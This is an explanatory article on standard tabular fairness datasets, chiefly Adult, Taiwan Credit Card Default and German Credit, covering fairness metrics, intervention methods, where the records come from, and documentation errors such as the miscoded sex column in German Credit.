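# Adult, Credit Card Default and other standard tabular fairness datasets: what they contain and what they can show

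## What tabular fairness benchmarks are and how they are used

Algorithmic fairness is a field of machine learning that studies whether predictive models treat groups of people differently, and how to change the models that do. Much of its evidence comes from tabular fairness benchmarks, which are public tables where each row describes one person. One column is the target label, which a model learns to predict, and at least one other is a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. Researchers compare the model's predictions across the groups defined by that attribute.

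The best-known tabular fairness dataset is Adult, an extract from a 1994 US census survey whose label is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For credit, researchers mostly use Credit Card Default, which covers 30,000 card holders in Taiwan in 2005, and German Credit, which labels 1,000 bank customers from the 1970s as good or bad risks. All three are free to download from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) machine learning repository. Researchers also often use COMPAS, a table of US criminal defendants, alongside them.

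### A typical experiment

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) follow the usual procedure in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*. They load Adult, choose sex as the protected attribute, and randomly split the 48,842 rows into 80% for training and 20% for testing. On the training rows they fit a classifier, a model that assigns each person one of the two labels. They use AdaBoost, which adds up the votes of 100 simple rules that each use a single column. They then compare the classifier's predictions on the test rows with the true labels, and 85.4% are correct. They also compute the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between the shares of men and women earning more than $50,000 whom the classifier labels correctly. The gap is 0.185, or 18.5 percentage points.

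The next step is a fairness intervention, a change to the data, the training or the predictions that is meant to shrink the gap. Asiaee and Aryan test several, including reweighing, an older method that weights each training row by its combination of group and label so that sex and income are unrelated in the weighted data. They train AdaBoost again on the weighted rows and repeat both measurements. Accuracy is now 85.3% and the gap is 0.115. These figures are averages over ten random splits. The gap has shrunk by more than a third, while accuracy has fallen by a tenth of a percentage point. Most papers in the field report results in this form. On German Credit, where a test set has only 200 people, the gap goes from 0.097 to 0.057 after reweighing, a change smaller than the standard deviation of the original gap across splits (0.049).

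Researchers report accuracy beside the gap because a model can eliminate the gap by giving everyone the same answer. One method in the same comparison has a gap of exactly zero on German Credit, with an accuracy of exactly 70.0% and no variation between splits. Since 700 of the 1,000 customers have the "good" label, the model probably classified everyone as a good risk.

Researchers must make several choices before computing any of these numbers. Users of the *AI Fairness 360* software must specify the protected column, the value that marks the privileged group, the features to keep, and the favourable label, which is the outcome that benefits the person who gets it (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018). The favourable label is easy to get backwards for the Taiwan table, because the label column marks people who default. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats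 not defaulting as the favourable label, so its equal opportunity gap concerns the customers who pay. Many researchers also delete rows with missing values. In Adult this leaves 45,222 people, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021).

### The fairness metrics

We can compute the common metrics by hand from an invented table of 40 loan applicants, 20 in a blue group and 20 in a green group. A model scores each applicant by estimating the probability that they will repay, and the lender approves everyone who scores 0.75. The example assumes we know whether each rejected applicant would have repaid, which no real lender can observe.

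| Group | Score | Decision | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.75 | Approve | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Blue | 0.125 | Reject | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Green | 0.75 | Approve | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Green | 0.125 | Reject | 16 | 2 | 14 |

G is the group, R is the score, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 if the lender approves. The base rate, the share of a group with the positive label, is 10/20 = 0.50 for the blue group and 5/20 = 0.25 for the green group.

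The demographic parity gap is the difference in approval rates:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = blue) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = green)| = 12/20 − 4/20 = 0.40

Demographic parity does not take repayment into account. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) compares it with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The green group's approval rate is a third of the blue group's, which is below that threshold.

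The equal opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates, that is, in the approval rates of people who would repay:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = blue) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = green)| = 9/10 − 3/5 = 0.30

Equalized odds is a stricter condition. It requires the same true positive rate in both groups and also the same false positive rate, the approval rate of people who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = blue) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = green), for y = 0 and y = 1

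The false positive rates here are 3/10 = 0.30 and 1/15 ≈ 0.07, a gap of 0.23, so the lender fails on both rates. To combine the two gaps into one number, Li and colleagues take the average, which is 0.27 here, while Le Quy and colleagues take the sum, 0.53. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which method each paper uses.

Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. A score is calibrated within groups if it means the same thing for everyone who receives it:

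P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and group g

Among applicants who score 0.75, 9 of 12 blue applicants and 3 of 4 green applicants would repay, which is 75% in both cases. Among those who score 0.125, 1 of 8 blue applicants and 2 of 16 green applicants would repay, which is 12.5% in both cases. The score is therefore perfectly calibrated, but the lender's decisions fail every other test. Unequal base rates tend to produce this kind of conflict.

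*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, and the case for preferring one metric to another goes back largely to this paper. It raised two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving reliable applicants in one group and unreliable ones in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction wherever base rates differ. In the invented table, a lender who predicted every repayment correctly would approve half of blue and a quarter of green, leaving a gap of 0.25. Equalized odds always permits perfect prediction, but unlike demographic parity it treats the recorded label as the truth, so its usefulness depends on how far that label can be trusted.

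### Where an intervention can act

Researchers sort interventions by when they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing changes the predictions of a trained model.

Learning fair representations, a pre-processing method by Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replaces each person's record with a vaguer description. The method places a number of prototypes, artificial points, among the real people. It then describes each person only by the probabilities of belonging to the various prototypes, with nearer prototypes getting higher probabilities. Training moves the prototypes about to minimise a weighted sum of three errors:

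L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y

L_z is the difference between the groups in their average probability of belonging to each prototype. L_x measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original columns, and L_y how badly they predict the label. The A's are weights that the researcher sets. If L_z reaches zero, the groups' average predictions are also equal, because each prediction is a weighted average over prototypes. On Adult, the largest remaining difference between men and women on any prototype was 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues imagined that an impartial party would build the representation and a vendor would then have to work from it.

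The reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues is an in-processing method. Its aim is the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose fairness gap stays within a chosen tolerance. The algorithm turns that limit into a price. It first trains an ordinary classifier. If the classifier approves green applicants too rarely, the algorithm raises the cost of rejecting a green applicant, trains again on the re-costed data, checks the gap, and adjusts the price once more. In symbols, it looks for the balance point of

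err(Q) + λ·(gap(Q) − tolerance)

where one side chooses the classifier Q to make the sum small and the other chooses the price λ ≥ 0 to make it large. (The full version has one price for each constraint.) What comes out is a collection of classifiers, one of which the system picks at random for each prediction. The approach works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples, and it does not need to know an applicant's group at the moment of decision.

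Group-specific thresholds, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, do require knowing each person's group. The method leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off score, with some randomness where a fixed cut-off cannot hit the target. In the invented table, the equal opportunity gap can be closed with the least loss of accuracy by keeping the rule for green and approving a random two-thirds of the high-scoring blue applicants. This closes the gap by lowering blue's true positive rate from 0.9 to 0.6, and expected accuracy falls from 33 correct decisions in 40 to 31. No green applicant gains a loan, but the result still counts as a complete success on this metric, which measures only the difference between the groups.

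Results on real datasets also depend on what one chooses to measure. Li and colleagues tested eight interventions on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and averaged the results over four types of classifier. The table gives their figures with no intervention and with one intervention from each stage.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
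| None | 0.849 | 0.181 | 0.096 |
| Correlation tuning (pre-processing) | 0.845 | 0.133 | 0.028 |
| Adversarial training (in-processing) | 0.841 | 0.048 | 0.218 |
| Equalized odds adjustment (post-processing) | 0.826 | 0.105 | 0.037 |

Adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict a person's sex from the first model's predictions, removed almost three-quarters of the demographic parity gap but more than doubled the equal opportunity gap. Whether it made the classifier fairer therefore depends on the metric. On the Taiwan Credit Card Default dataset, the demographic parity gap between the sexes was only 0.021 before any intervention, so there was little to remove.

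### How a few tables became standard

Fairness researchers used German Credit before Adult. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, used it to test a way of finding discriminatory rules in data, and argued that deleting the protected columns is not enough because other information can stand in for them. A year later, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, used Adult in their work on finding accurate models whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), who traced this history in *Retiring Adult*, know of no earlier fairness paper that used Adult. They say it was chosen partly for the protected attributes it happened to contain. They credit Zemel and colleagues' *Learning fair representations*, which tested its method on both Adult and German Credit,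 with making Adult popular. That method became a standard baseline, which gave later researchers a reason to run their own methods on the same data.

Software toolkits have made the standard datasets easier to use. IBM released AI Fairness 360 in 2018 with more than 71 metrics, nine mitigation algorithms and ready-made loaders for seven datasets, including Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. Bellamy and colleagues wanted it to give researchers a common platform for comparing algorithms and to help bring those algorithms into industrial use. The other major toolkit, Fairlearn, began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project. It pairs its code with teaching material on the social context of a system (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, *Fairlearn*, 2023). Adult is one of the few standard examples in both toolkits.

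*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest count of the datasets researchers have used. It covers 558 articles whose titles and content concerned fairness, drawn from seven major conferences and a number of workshops between 2014 and June 2021. Adult appeared in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81, German Credit in 35 and Credit Card Default in 11. Credit Card Default ranked ninth, with about a tenth of Adult's use, so it is a standard dataset in a weaker sense than Adult. More than 100 of the 226 datasets documented appeared only once. Ding and colleagues searched Google Scholar without restricting the venue and found more than 300 fairness papers that used Adult.

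These counts are old, but researchers still use these datasets. Asiaee and Aryan published their comparison on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS in February 2026. In April, Li and colleagues used Adult, COMPAS and the Taiwan table to test whether large language models mitigate bias better than older methods do. Two papers cannot show how common this choice still is, but neither gives much justification for it. Li and colleagues call their three datasets "well-established benchmarks".

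### Claims about methods and claims about domains

An experiment of this kind can be used to support a claim about a method or a claim about a domain. A claim about a method is that one technique reduces a fairness metric more than another, or does so with less loss of accuracy, as in "Reweighing cuts the equal opportunity gap with almost no loss of accuracy." A claim about a domain is that real lenders or employers treat people unfairly, or would treat them more fairly if they adopted the technique, as in "Reweighing would make hiring fairer to women." Results on Adult are not direct evidence for this claim about hiring, because the people in the dataset were not applying for jobs.

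Ding and colleagues built new prediction tasks from US census surveys, including ACSIncome, a much larger replacement for Adult. Social scientists use the same surveys to study inequality in income, employment and housing, but Ding and colleagues write that "our contribution is not in this direction". Their datasets are for comparing methods, studying how fairness criteria relate to one another, and testing whether a method that works in one setting also works in another.

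Other authors are less careful, usually in their introductions. Bellamy and colleagues open with mortgage lending, hiring and prison sentencing. Li and colleagues say their three tables come from "fairness-critical decision domains", one of which is income prediction, although predicting a survey respondent's income is not a decision about that person. The lending and hiring examples explain why the research matters, but they can easily lead a reader to think the experiments were about lending and hiring too.

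Claims about methods and claims about domains can fail independently because they rest on different assumptions. A claim about a method does not require Adult to resemble any employer's files, but the ranking of methods must hold on other data. A claim about a domain requires that the people in the dataset resemble real applicants, that the label measures what the decision-maker cares about, and that the prediction corresponds to something a lender or employer would do. Even in a lender's own complete records, a measured gap could have more than one explanation, because all the metrics above depend only on the joint distribution of group, label and prediction or score. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can share that distribution but differ in how the data arose and in whether most people would call them fair.

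## The Adult income dataset: where its records come from

Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi, who worked at the computer company Silicon Graphics, released Adult in 1996, thirteen years before its first known use in research on discrimination. Fabris and colleagues conclude that Becker and Kohavi made the dataset to benchmark learning algorithms, and that they probably chose census records as a real-world source of socially relevant data. Becker and Kohavi published error rates for 16 algorithms on it, from 14.05% to 21.42%, but did not break them down by sex or race.

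The records in the Adult dataset come from the March 1994 interviews of the Current Population Survey (CPS). The dataset's official page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), lists a donation date of 30 April 1996 and gives the source only as "the 1994 Census database". That description is misleading because the United States holds a census every ten years and held none in 1994.

### The survey

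The CPS is a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the US government uses to calculate the official unemployment figures. A yearly supplement adds further questions, including some about income in the previous calendar year. This is why Columbia University's Center on Poverty and Social Policy (2025) pairs each survey year with the year before it. Adult's records come from the 1994 survey, so its incomes are for 1993.

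The Census Bureau chose the households by dividing the country into strata, picking one county or group of counties from each, and then sampling addresses within it. According to Fabris and colleagues, the March 1994 survey reached over 70,000 households in nearly 2,000 counties. The Bureau also added 2,500 housing units to get more reliable figures on the Hispanic population. Trained interviewers visited or telephoned people and typed their answers into laptops.

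Few machine learning datasets are collected this carefully. Ding and colleagues contrast the Census Bureau's methods with those of researchers who put datasets together ad hoc, sometimes without the consent of the people in them. They also point out that the law requires people to answer some Census Bureau surveys, which keeps response rates high. Adult doesn't have this advantage, because the CPS is voluntary.

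### The filters

Becker kept only the records that met four conditions, written here with the survey's own column names:

(AAGE > 16) and (AGI > 100) and (AFNLWGT > 1) and (HRSWK > 0)

To be included, a person had to be at least 17, have an adjusted gross income above $100, have a survey weight above 1, and work at least one hour a week. These filters were meant to produce "a set of reasonably clean records", but they also changed the population that the data describe. The Census Bureau had designed its sample to represent the whole country, including people who were retired, unemployed or looking after children, whereas Adult covers people with working hours and taxable income. It therefore leaves out the typical unemployed job-seeker, who would clearly be relevant to a study of hiring.

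Becker and Kohavi then replaced the income figure with a label for whether it exceeded $50,000, a high cut-off for 1993 incomes that has a large effect on fairness results. They also split the 48,842 records at random into a training file of 32,561 and a test file of 16,281, although many researchers now make their own splits.

### What a row contains

Each row has 14 features and the label. The last column of the table below shows one person's record from *adult census income*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face.

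| Kind | Column | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | age | 17 to 90 | 90 |
| Demographic | sex | 2 categories | Female |
| Demographic | race | 5 categories | White |
| Demographic | native-country | 41 categories | United-States |
| Education | education | 16 levels | HS-grad |
| Education | education-num | 1 to 16 | 9 |
| Family | marital-status | 7 categories | Widowed |
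| Family | relationship | 6 categories | Not-in-family |
| Work | workclass | 8 categories | ? |
| Work | occupation | 14 categories | ? |
| Work | hours-per-week | 1 to 99 | 40 |
| Investments | capital-gain | $0 to $99,999 | 0 |
| Investments | capital-loss | $0 to $4,356 | 4,356 |
| Survey design | fnlwgt | about 12,300 to 1.49 million | 77,053 |
| Label | income | up to $50,000, or more | up to $50,000 |

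One record in the Adult dataset is for a 90-year-old widow who finished high school and works 40 hours a week, with no employer or occupation listed. It is impossible to tell from the dataset whether her circumstances were unusual or the record is wrong.

The education-num column duplicates the education column, with each level written as a number. The relationship column gives the person's role in the household, such as "Husband", "Wife" or "Own-child", so it often reveals the person's sex. Some people in the dataset live together, but the dataset does not show which ones, so a random split can put a husband in the training set and his wife in the test set.

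### Missing and capped values

A question mark stands for a missing value. Le Quy and colleagues count 2,809 in occupation, 2,799 in workclass and 857 in native-country. Many rows lack more than one of these values, so only 3,620 rows, or 7.4% of the total, have gaps. Fabris and colleagues suggest that respondents could not remember the information or that someone failed to record or code it properly.

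Deleting these rows leaves 45,222. About 13% of the people deleted have incomes above $50,000, compared with 25% of those who remain. Because so few people are deleted, the overall share of high incomes rises only from 23.9% to 24.8%.

The Census Bureau also capped capital gains at $99,999 to make it harder to identify wealthy individuals. A person who made $100,000 by selling shares therefore has the same recorded gain as one who made $10 million.

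### The survey weight

The fnlwgt column, short for "final weight", is the hardest one to interpret. Surveys need weights because they reach some kinds of people more often than others. Suppose a survey interviews one person in 500 in a small state and one in 3,000 in a large state. It reaches ten people in each, and finds four high earners in the small state and two in the large one. Counting rows gives 6 high earners in 20, or 30%. But each person in the small state stands for 500 people and each person in the large state for 3,000, so the better estimate is

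(4 × 500 + 2 × 3,000) / (10 × 500 + 10 × 3,000) = 8,000 / 35,000 ≈ 23%

According to *CPS Weights*, a guide from IPUMS CPS, an archive that distributes the survey's data, users must apply weights to get representative statistics. The weights for the annual supplement correct for unequal chances of selection, failed interviews and the extra Hispanic households. They also match the sample to the population's known make-up by age, sex and race. The U.S. Census Bureau adjusts for such characteristics because they are closely correlated with labour force participation.

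Most fairness researchers ignore the weight, and Le Quy and colleagues delete the column on the advice of earlier papers, which is reasonable for training a classifier. Terran Lane and Kohavi gave the same advice about classifiers when they donated a larger, related dataset, described in UCI KDD Archive's *Census-Income Database* (2000), but they added that anyone who wants to do "real analysis and derive conclusions" must use the weight. Without weights, the share of women in Adult with incomes above $50,000 is not an estimate of the share among American working women, and the same is true of any gap between groups. This is a serious problem for claims about the American workforce, but it does little harm to claims about a method, as long as every method runs on the same rows.

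Restoring the weights would not be simple, because nobody is sure what fnlwgt is. Ding and colleagues compared it with every weight in the IPUMS files for 1994 and found one with a similar distribution, but no exact match. This may be because the survey has several weights. IPUMS CPS distinguishes the "final" weight for the monthly survey from the weight for the annual supplement, and recommends the second for supplement data. Lane and Kohavi's sibling dataset uses the column MARSUPWT, apparently the March supplement weight. Adult's filter refers to AFNLWGT, so Becker may have taken the monthly weight instead.

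The fnlwgt values are too large to be literal counts of the people each row represents, though *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes them that way. Even if every row had the smallest weight in the column, about 12,300, the dataset would represent 600 million people, more than twice the US population at the time. IPUMS stores the monthly weight as a whole number with four implied decimal places, and Adult's column probably has implied decimals too. With two of them, the widow in the example would represent about 771 people, not 77,053.

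Deleting the weight column can also make different people look like duplicates. The 2026 paper dropped fnlwgt and education-num and then removed "duplicates", which reduced 32,562 rows to 26,904. Hardly any rows in Adult are identical when fnlwgt is included, so most of the 5,658 deleted rows probably described different people with the same age, job, education and so on. Removing them makes common kinds of people look rarer than they were in the survey.

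### Where the income figure comes from

Fabris and colleagues describe Adult's attributes as self-reported and mention that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys. But Lane and Kohavi state that Adult's label comes from adjusted gross income. Respondents did not give interviewers that figure. Lane and Kohavi's sibling dataset uses total personal income instead, and they warn that the two labels may behave differently.

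IPUMS CPS defines adjusted gross income as a person's pre-tax income from taxable sources, minus items such as alimony and certain retirement contributions. The Census Bureau estimated this number with a tax model instead of asking respondents for it. The model simulates people's tax returns using the survey and outside sources such as Internal Revenue Service statistics. The capital gains and losses came from the same model, so the widow's loss of $4,356 is also an estimate. Under-reporting may still affect the label, since the model relies partly on what people told the interviewers.

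The label also may not always describe one person's income. According to IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1*, the entry for adjusted gross income from 1992 to 2010, the value comes from the head of the tax filing unit, meaning the person or couple covered by one tax return. If Adult used this variable, the label for someone who files jointly may reflect the couple's combined income. This would not matter much for a general test of learning algorithms, but it would matter more when researchers compare men with women, because part of the measured difference could come from who is married and how they file their taxes.

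### Reconstructing the dataset

For 25 years, researchers used Adult without a public record of exactly which survey variables it contained. Ding and colleagues identified the variables in 2021, with Becker and Kohavi answering their questions. The documentation of the sibling dataset pointed them to the CPS. They then matched Adult's 15 columns, including the label, to more than 400 candidate variables in the 1994 supplement.

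For each column in turn, they found candidates with a keyword search and used the survey's documentation to translate each candidate's codes into Adult's. They then searched the table they had rebuilt so far for the closest match to each Adult row. They accepted a candidate only if every Adult row had an exact match on the new column and all the columns already accepted.

This test becomes stricter as the table grows. A wrong variable could easily pass by itself, because many people are the same age or work the same number of hours. It is much less likely to match all 48,842 rows when combined with the right age, occupation, education and marital status.

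Thirteen of the 15 columns matched. The native-country column matched for the vast majority of rows, but Ding and colleagues had to recode people from Russia and Guyana as "unknown" to match the rest. Neither country appears in Adult's documentation, and they do not know why. The other exception was the weight column, fnlwgt, so they could not apply Becker's filter on it. The remaining filters gave them 49,531 rows, 689 more than in Adult. They think the missing filter probably explains the difference.

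With the reconstruction, researchers can check most of Adult's columns against the Census Bureau's own definitions. It also recovers income in dollars, whereas Adult records only whether income was above a cut-off. The recovered figure may be capped. Ding and colleagues do not name the variable they used, but if it was the IPUMS variable for adjusted gross income, the cap is $99,999, because that variable has only five digits in those years. That is high enough for their experiment, which moved the cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000 and measured how the accuracy and fairness of the same methods changed.

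## The Taiwan and German credit datasets

Credit Card Default and German Credit come from the records of two banks, and their labels describe how customers repaid real debts, so they look closer to real lending than Adult does. But the official documentation of both datasets has faults. German Credit's are so severe that nobody can tell which customers were women, although researchers still publish results by sex.

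### The debt crisis behind the Taiwan data

Yeh and Lien (2009), in *The comparisons of data mining techniques for the predictive accuracy of probability*, studied the customers of one Taiwanese bank during a national debt crisis. Banks competing for market share had given credit cards and cash cards to people who did not qualify for them, and most cardholders ran up heavy debts whether or not they could repay. The data end in October 2005, when 22% of the customers defaulted, before the peak in missed payments that forecasters expected in the third quarter of 2006. Many of the customers probably got their cards while lending standards were unusually low, so the 22% figure is a poor guide to default rates in ordinary times.

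Yeh and Lien were studying prediction accuracy, not fairness. They wanted to know which of six methods, including logistic regression and neural networks, gives the most accurate probability of default. They argued that a probability is more useful for controlling risk than a verdict of "risky" or "not risky". Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody can observe a customer's true probability of default, only whether the customer defaults.

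Their solution was to sort the customers by the probability that a model had predicted for them. For each customer, they then took the 50 people just below and the 50 just above in the ranking, and calculated the share of the whole group that had defaulted:

P_i = (Y_(i−50) + … + Y_i + … + Y_(i+50)) / 101

Y is 1 for a customer who defaulted and 0 for one who paid. If 20 of the 101 customers defaulted, the estimated true probability for the customer in the middle is about 20%. Yeh and Lien then fitted a straight line relating these estimates to each model's predictions. A perfect model would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, with every point on the line (an R² of 1). The neural network came closest, with a slope of 0.998, an intercept of 0.0145 and an R² of 0.965. Logistic regression had a slope of 1.233 and an R² of 0.794.

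This test measures calibration across all customers together, so a model could pass it while overestimating the risk for women and underestimating it for men. Yeh and Lien used sex, age, education and marital status as ordinary inputs and did not report results by group.

### What the Taiwan dataset contains

Yeh donated the data to UCI in January 2016, seven years after the paper came out. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) has 30,000 rows, but the paper reports 25,000 customers, of whom 5,529 defaulted. The default rate is 22.12% in both, and the UCI page does not explain the difference in size. The paper also reports that 87.88% of customers paid, although its own counts give 77.88%. It describes the source only as "an important bank" and does not explain how the customers were selected.

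Each row has 23 features. The first is the credit limit in New Taiwan dollars, which ranges from NT$10,000 to NT$1,000,000 according to Le Quy and colleagues. The limit includes supplementary credit for the customer's family, so it is not always one person's limit. The next four features are sex, education, marital status and age.

The other 18 features cover the six months from April to September 2005, with three columns for each month:

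- Repayment status: whether the customer was up to date, or how many months behind.
- Bill amount: the balance on that month's statement.
- Payment amount: how much the customer paid that month.

The most recent month comes first, so the column PAY_0 holds the repayment status for September and PAY_2 the status for August. There is no PAY_1. The label records whether the customer defaulted in the following month, October.

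Everyone in the Taiwan dataset already had a credit card. Fairlearn, whose software includes the dataset, describes the label as whether an "applicant" defaulted, which suggests a decision about whether to issue a card. A bank making that decision would not have the 18 monthly columns, which describe how the customer used the card, or the credit limit, which it would not yet have set. That leaves only sex, education, marital status and age as features. The dataset could at most help a bank decide how to treat existing customers, for example whether to lower someone's limit.

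### Undocumented codes in the Taiwan data

The official code book does not explain every value in the file. Le Quy and colleagues found seven values for education, but the code book explains only four. Marital status and repayment status also have undocumented codes, so researchers have to guess what they mean. *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* (2022) and *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (2023) handle the undocumented codes differently.

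| Column | Code | UCI code book | *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* | *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0, 5, 6 | Not listed | Other | Changed to 4 (other) |
| Marital status | 0 | Not listed | Other | Changed to 3 (other) |
| Marital status | 3 | Other | Divorced | Other |
| Repayment status | −2 | Not listed | Did not use the card | Changed to −1 (paid duly) |
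| Repayment status | −1 | Paid duly | Paid in full | Paid duly |
| Repayment status | 0 | Not listed | Used revolving credit | No change |

The repayment codes matter most for predicting default. Suppose a customer gets a bill for NT$40,000, pays NT$2,000 on time and carries the rest into the next month. Many people use credit cards this way, but the code book has no value for it. Reading 0 as revolving credit is a plausible guess because it fills this gap. If −2 means that the customer did not use the card, changing it to −1 is harder to justify, because that treats these customers as if they had paid off a bill.

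The UCI page lists no missing values, and Le Quy and colleagues keep all 30,000 rows after cleaning. But some of the undocumented codes, such as a marital status of 0, could easily be missing answers. Uncertainty about the codes doesn't directly affect a comparison between men and women, though Le Quy and colleagues also list education and marital status as protected attributes for this dataset. A researcher comparing divorced with married customers would first have to decide whether code 3 means divorced.

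*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses the Taiwan dataset to predict default but does not analyse its protected attributes, on the grounds that the demographic columns are "coarse and Taiwan-specific".

Later authors have also misdescribed the data. *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* dates the records to 2015. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reports that the bank lent an average of 167,000 US dollars. That figure is the average credit limit, not the average loan, and it is in New Taiwan dollars, worth about US$5,000 at the time.

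### Where German Credit comes from

The German Credit records are 30 years older than the Taiwanese ones. Fabris and colleagues trace them to a regional bank in southern Germany, most likely Hypo Bank. Walter Häußler, who worked there, used them in the late 1970s for a doctoral thesis on automated credit decisions. Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg presumably passed the data on to Statlog, a European project that compared learning algorithms. Someone at Strathclyde University gave the data to UCI in 1994.

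The German credit dataset covers 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975. The bank had granted all of them, so the data has no rejected applicants. A loan is "good" if the customer paid every instalment on time and "bad" if anything went wrong, from a late payment to a default. Bad loans make up 300 of the 1,000, a far larger share than in the bank's actual lending, because whoever drew the sample deliberately included more of them to make the two classes more balanced.

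The 20 features describe the loan (its purpose, length and amount), the customer's finances (such as savings and credit history) and personal circumstances (such as age, job and housing). The customers were 19 to 75 years old, with a median age of 33. The real loan amounts were transformed with an unknown formula that preserved their order, so a loan recorded as 4,000 marks was larger than one recorded as 2,000, but not necessarily twice as large.

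The original release, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), also comes with a cost matrix that users are supposed to apply. Classifying a bad customer as good costs 5, and classifying a good customer as bad costs 1. Plain accuracy, which Asiaee and Aryan report, ignores this difference. Approving all 1,000 customers is 70% accurate and costs 300 × 5 = 1,500, while rejecting them all is 30% accurate but costs 700 × 1 = 700.

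### Grömping's correction

In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping, of Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, showed that much of the 1994 code table was wrong. Grömping worked from another copy of the data, published by the University of Munich, and from several German-language sources. The UCI Machine Learning Repository provides the corrected version as *South German Credit* (2019).

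The most serious error for fairness research is in the column that combines sex with marital status. No other column records sex.

| Code | Customers | 1994 code table | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A91 | 50 | Divorced or separated man | Divorced or separated man |
| A92 | 310 | Divorced, separated or married woman | Divorced, separated or married woman, or single man |
| A93 | 548 | Single man | Married or widowed man |
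| A94 | 92 | Married or widowed man | Single woman |
| A95 | 0 | Single woman | Not used |

Researchers who follow the 1994 table classify the 310 customers with code A92 as women and everyone else as men. This puts an unknown number of single men in the female group and all 92 single women, the only customers in the dataset known to be women, in the male group.

The corrected table identifies 598 men and 92 women, and the other 310 customers could be either. The dataset could therefore contain from 92 to 402 women. Even these limits are uncertain, because the code table has no category for widowed women. Dropping the 310 ambiguous customers would leave a comparison between single women and men who were married, widowed, divorced or separated, so any gap could come from marital status instead of sex.

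The labels in the foreign worker column are reversed. According to the 1994 table, more than 95% of the customers were foreign workers, but the true figure is below 5%. The mistake does not change the size of a gap between the two groups, but a model that seems to favour foreign workers actually favours everyone else.

Fabris and colleagues count mistakes in eight more variables. The table below gives one wrong code from each of six columns.

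| Column | Code | 1994 code table | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | A14 | No checking account | 200 marks or more |
| Credit history | A34 | Critical account, or credits at other banks | All credits at this bank repaid duly |
| Purpose of loan | A43 | Radio or television | Furniture or equipment |
| Savings | A65 | Unknown, or no savings | 1,000 marks or more |
| Property | A121 | Real estate | Unknown, or no property |
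| Housing | A152 | Owns home | Rents home |

Some columns that look like ordinary numbers are also codes. The instalment rate is supposed to be a percentage of disposable income, but it only takes values from 1 to 4. A 4 means that instalments take less than 20% of the customer's income and a 1 means that they take at least 35%, so a higher number means a lighter burden.

Most of these errors don't affect a classifier's accuracy, because the algorithm receives the same codes whatever people believe they mean. But they do affect anyone who tries to explain the classifier. If it learns that customers with code A34 tend to repay, someone using the 1994 table would conclude that a "critical account" is a good sign, when these customers had actually repaid all their credits at the bank. Errors in the codes for sex also change the fairness result, because researchers use the code table to decide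 who belongs to which group.

### Recent papers that still use sex

Fabris and colleagues cite eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used sex as a protected attribute on German Credit after Grömping published the correction. Researchers still do this. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) treats sex, foreign worker status and age as the dataset's protected variables, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats that description. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) mentions gender and age as demographic attributes and describes the dataset's reputation as "a reliable benchmark".

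Asiaee and Aryan's comparison from February 2026 also uses sex, so the gap that reweighing narrowed on German Credit was not between men and women. In May, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) used gender to study whether credit models treat the sexes consistently. In June, *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* justified its choice of sex by citing the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Germany's equal treatment law. These laws are a good reason to care about sex discrimination in German lending, but German Credit cannot be used to measure it because the column does not record sex. *FairLint-DL* (2026), from September, uses age and sex and reports that German Credit satisfies the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.94.

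*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) counts "male single" and "male divorced/separated" as men, and "female single" and "female divorced/separated" as women. Nobody in the dataset has the code for "female single", so the female group apparently consists only of code A92, which mixes women with single men. The paper's description of the variable does not mention code A94, which contains the actual single women.

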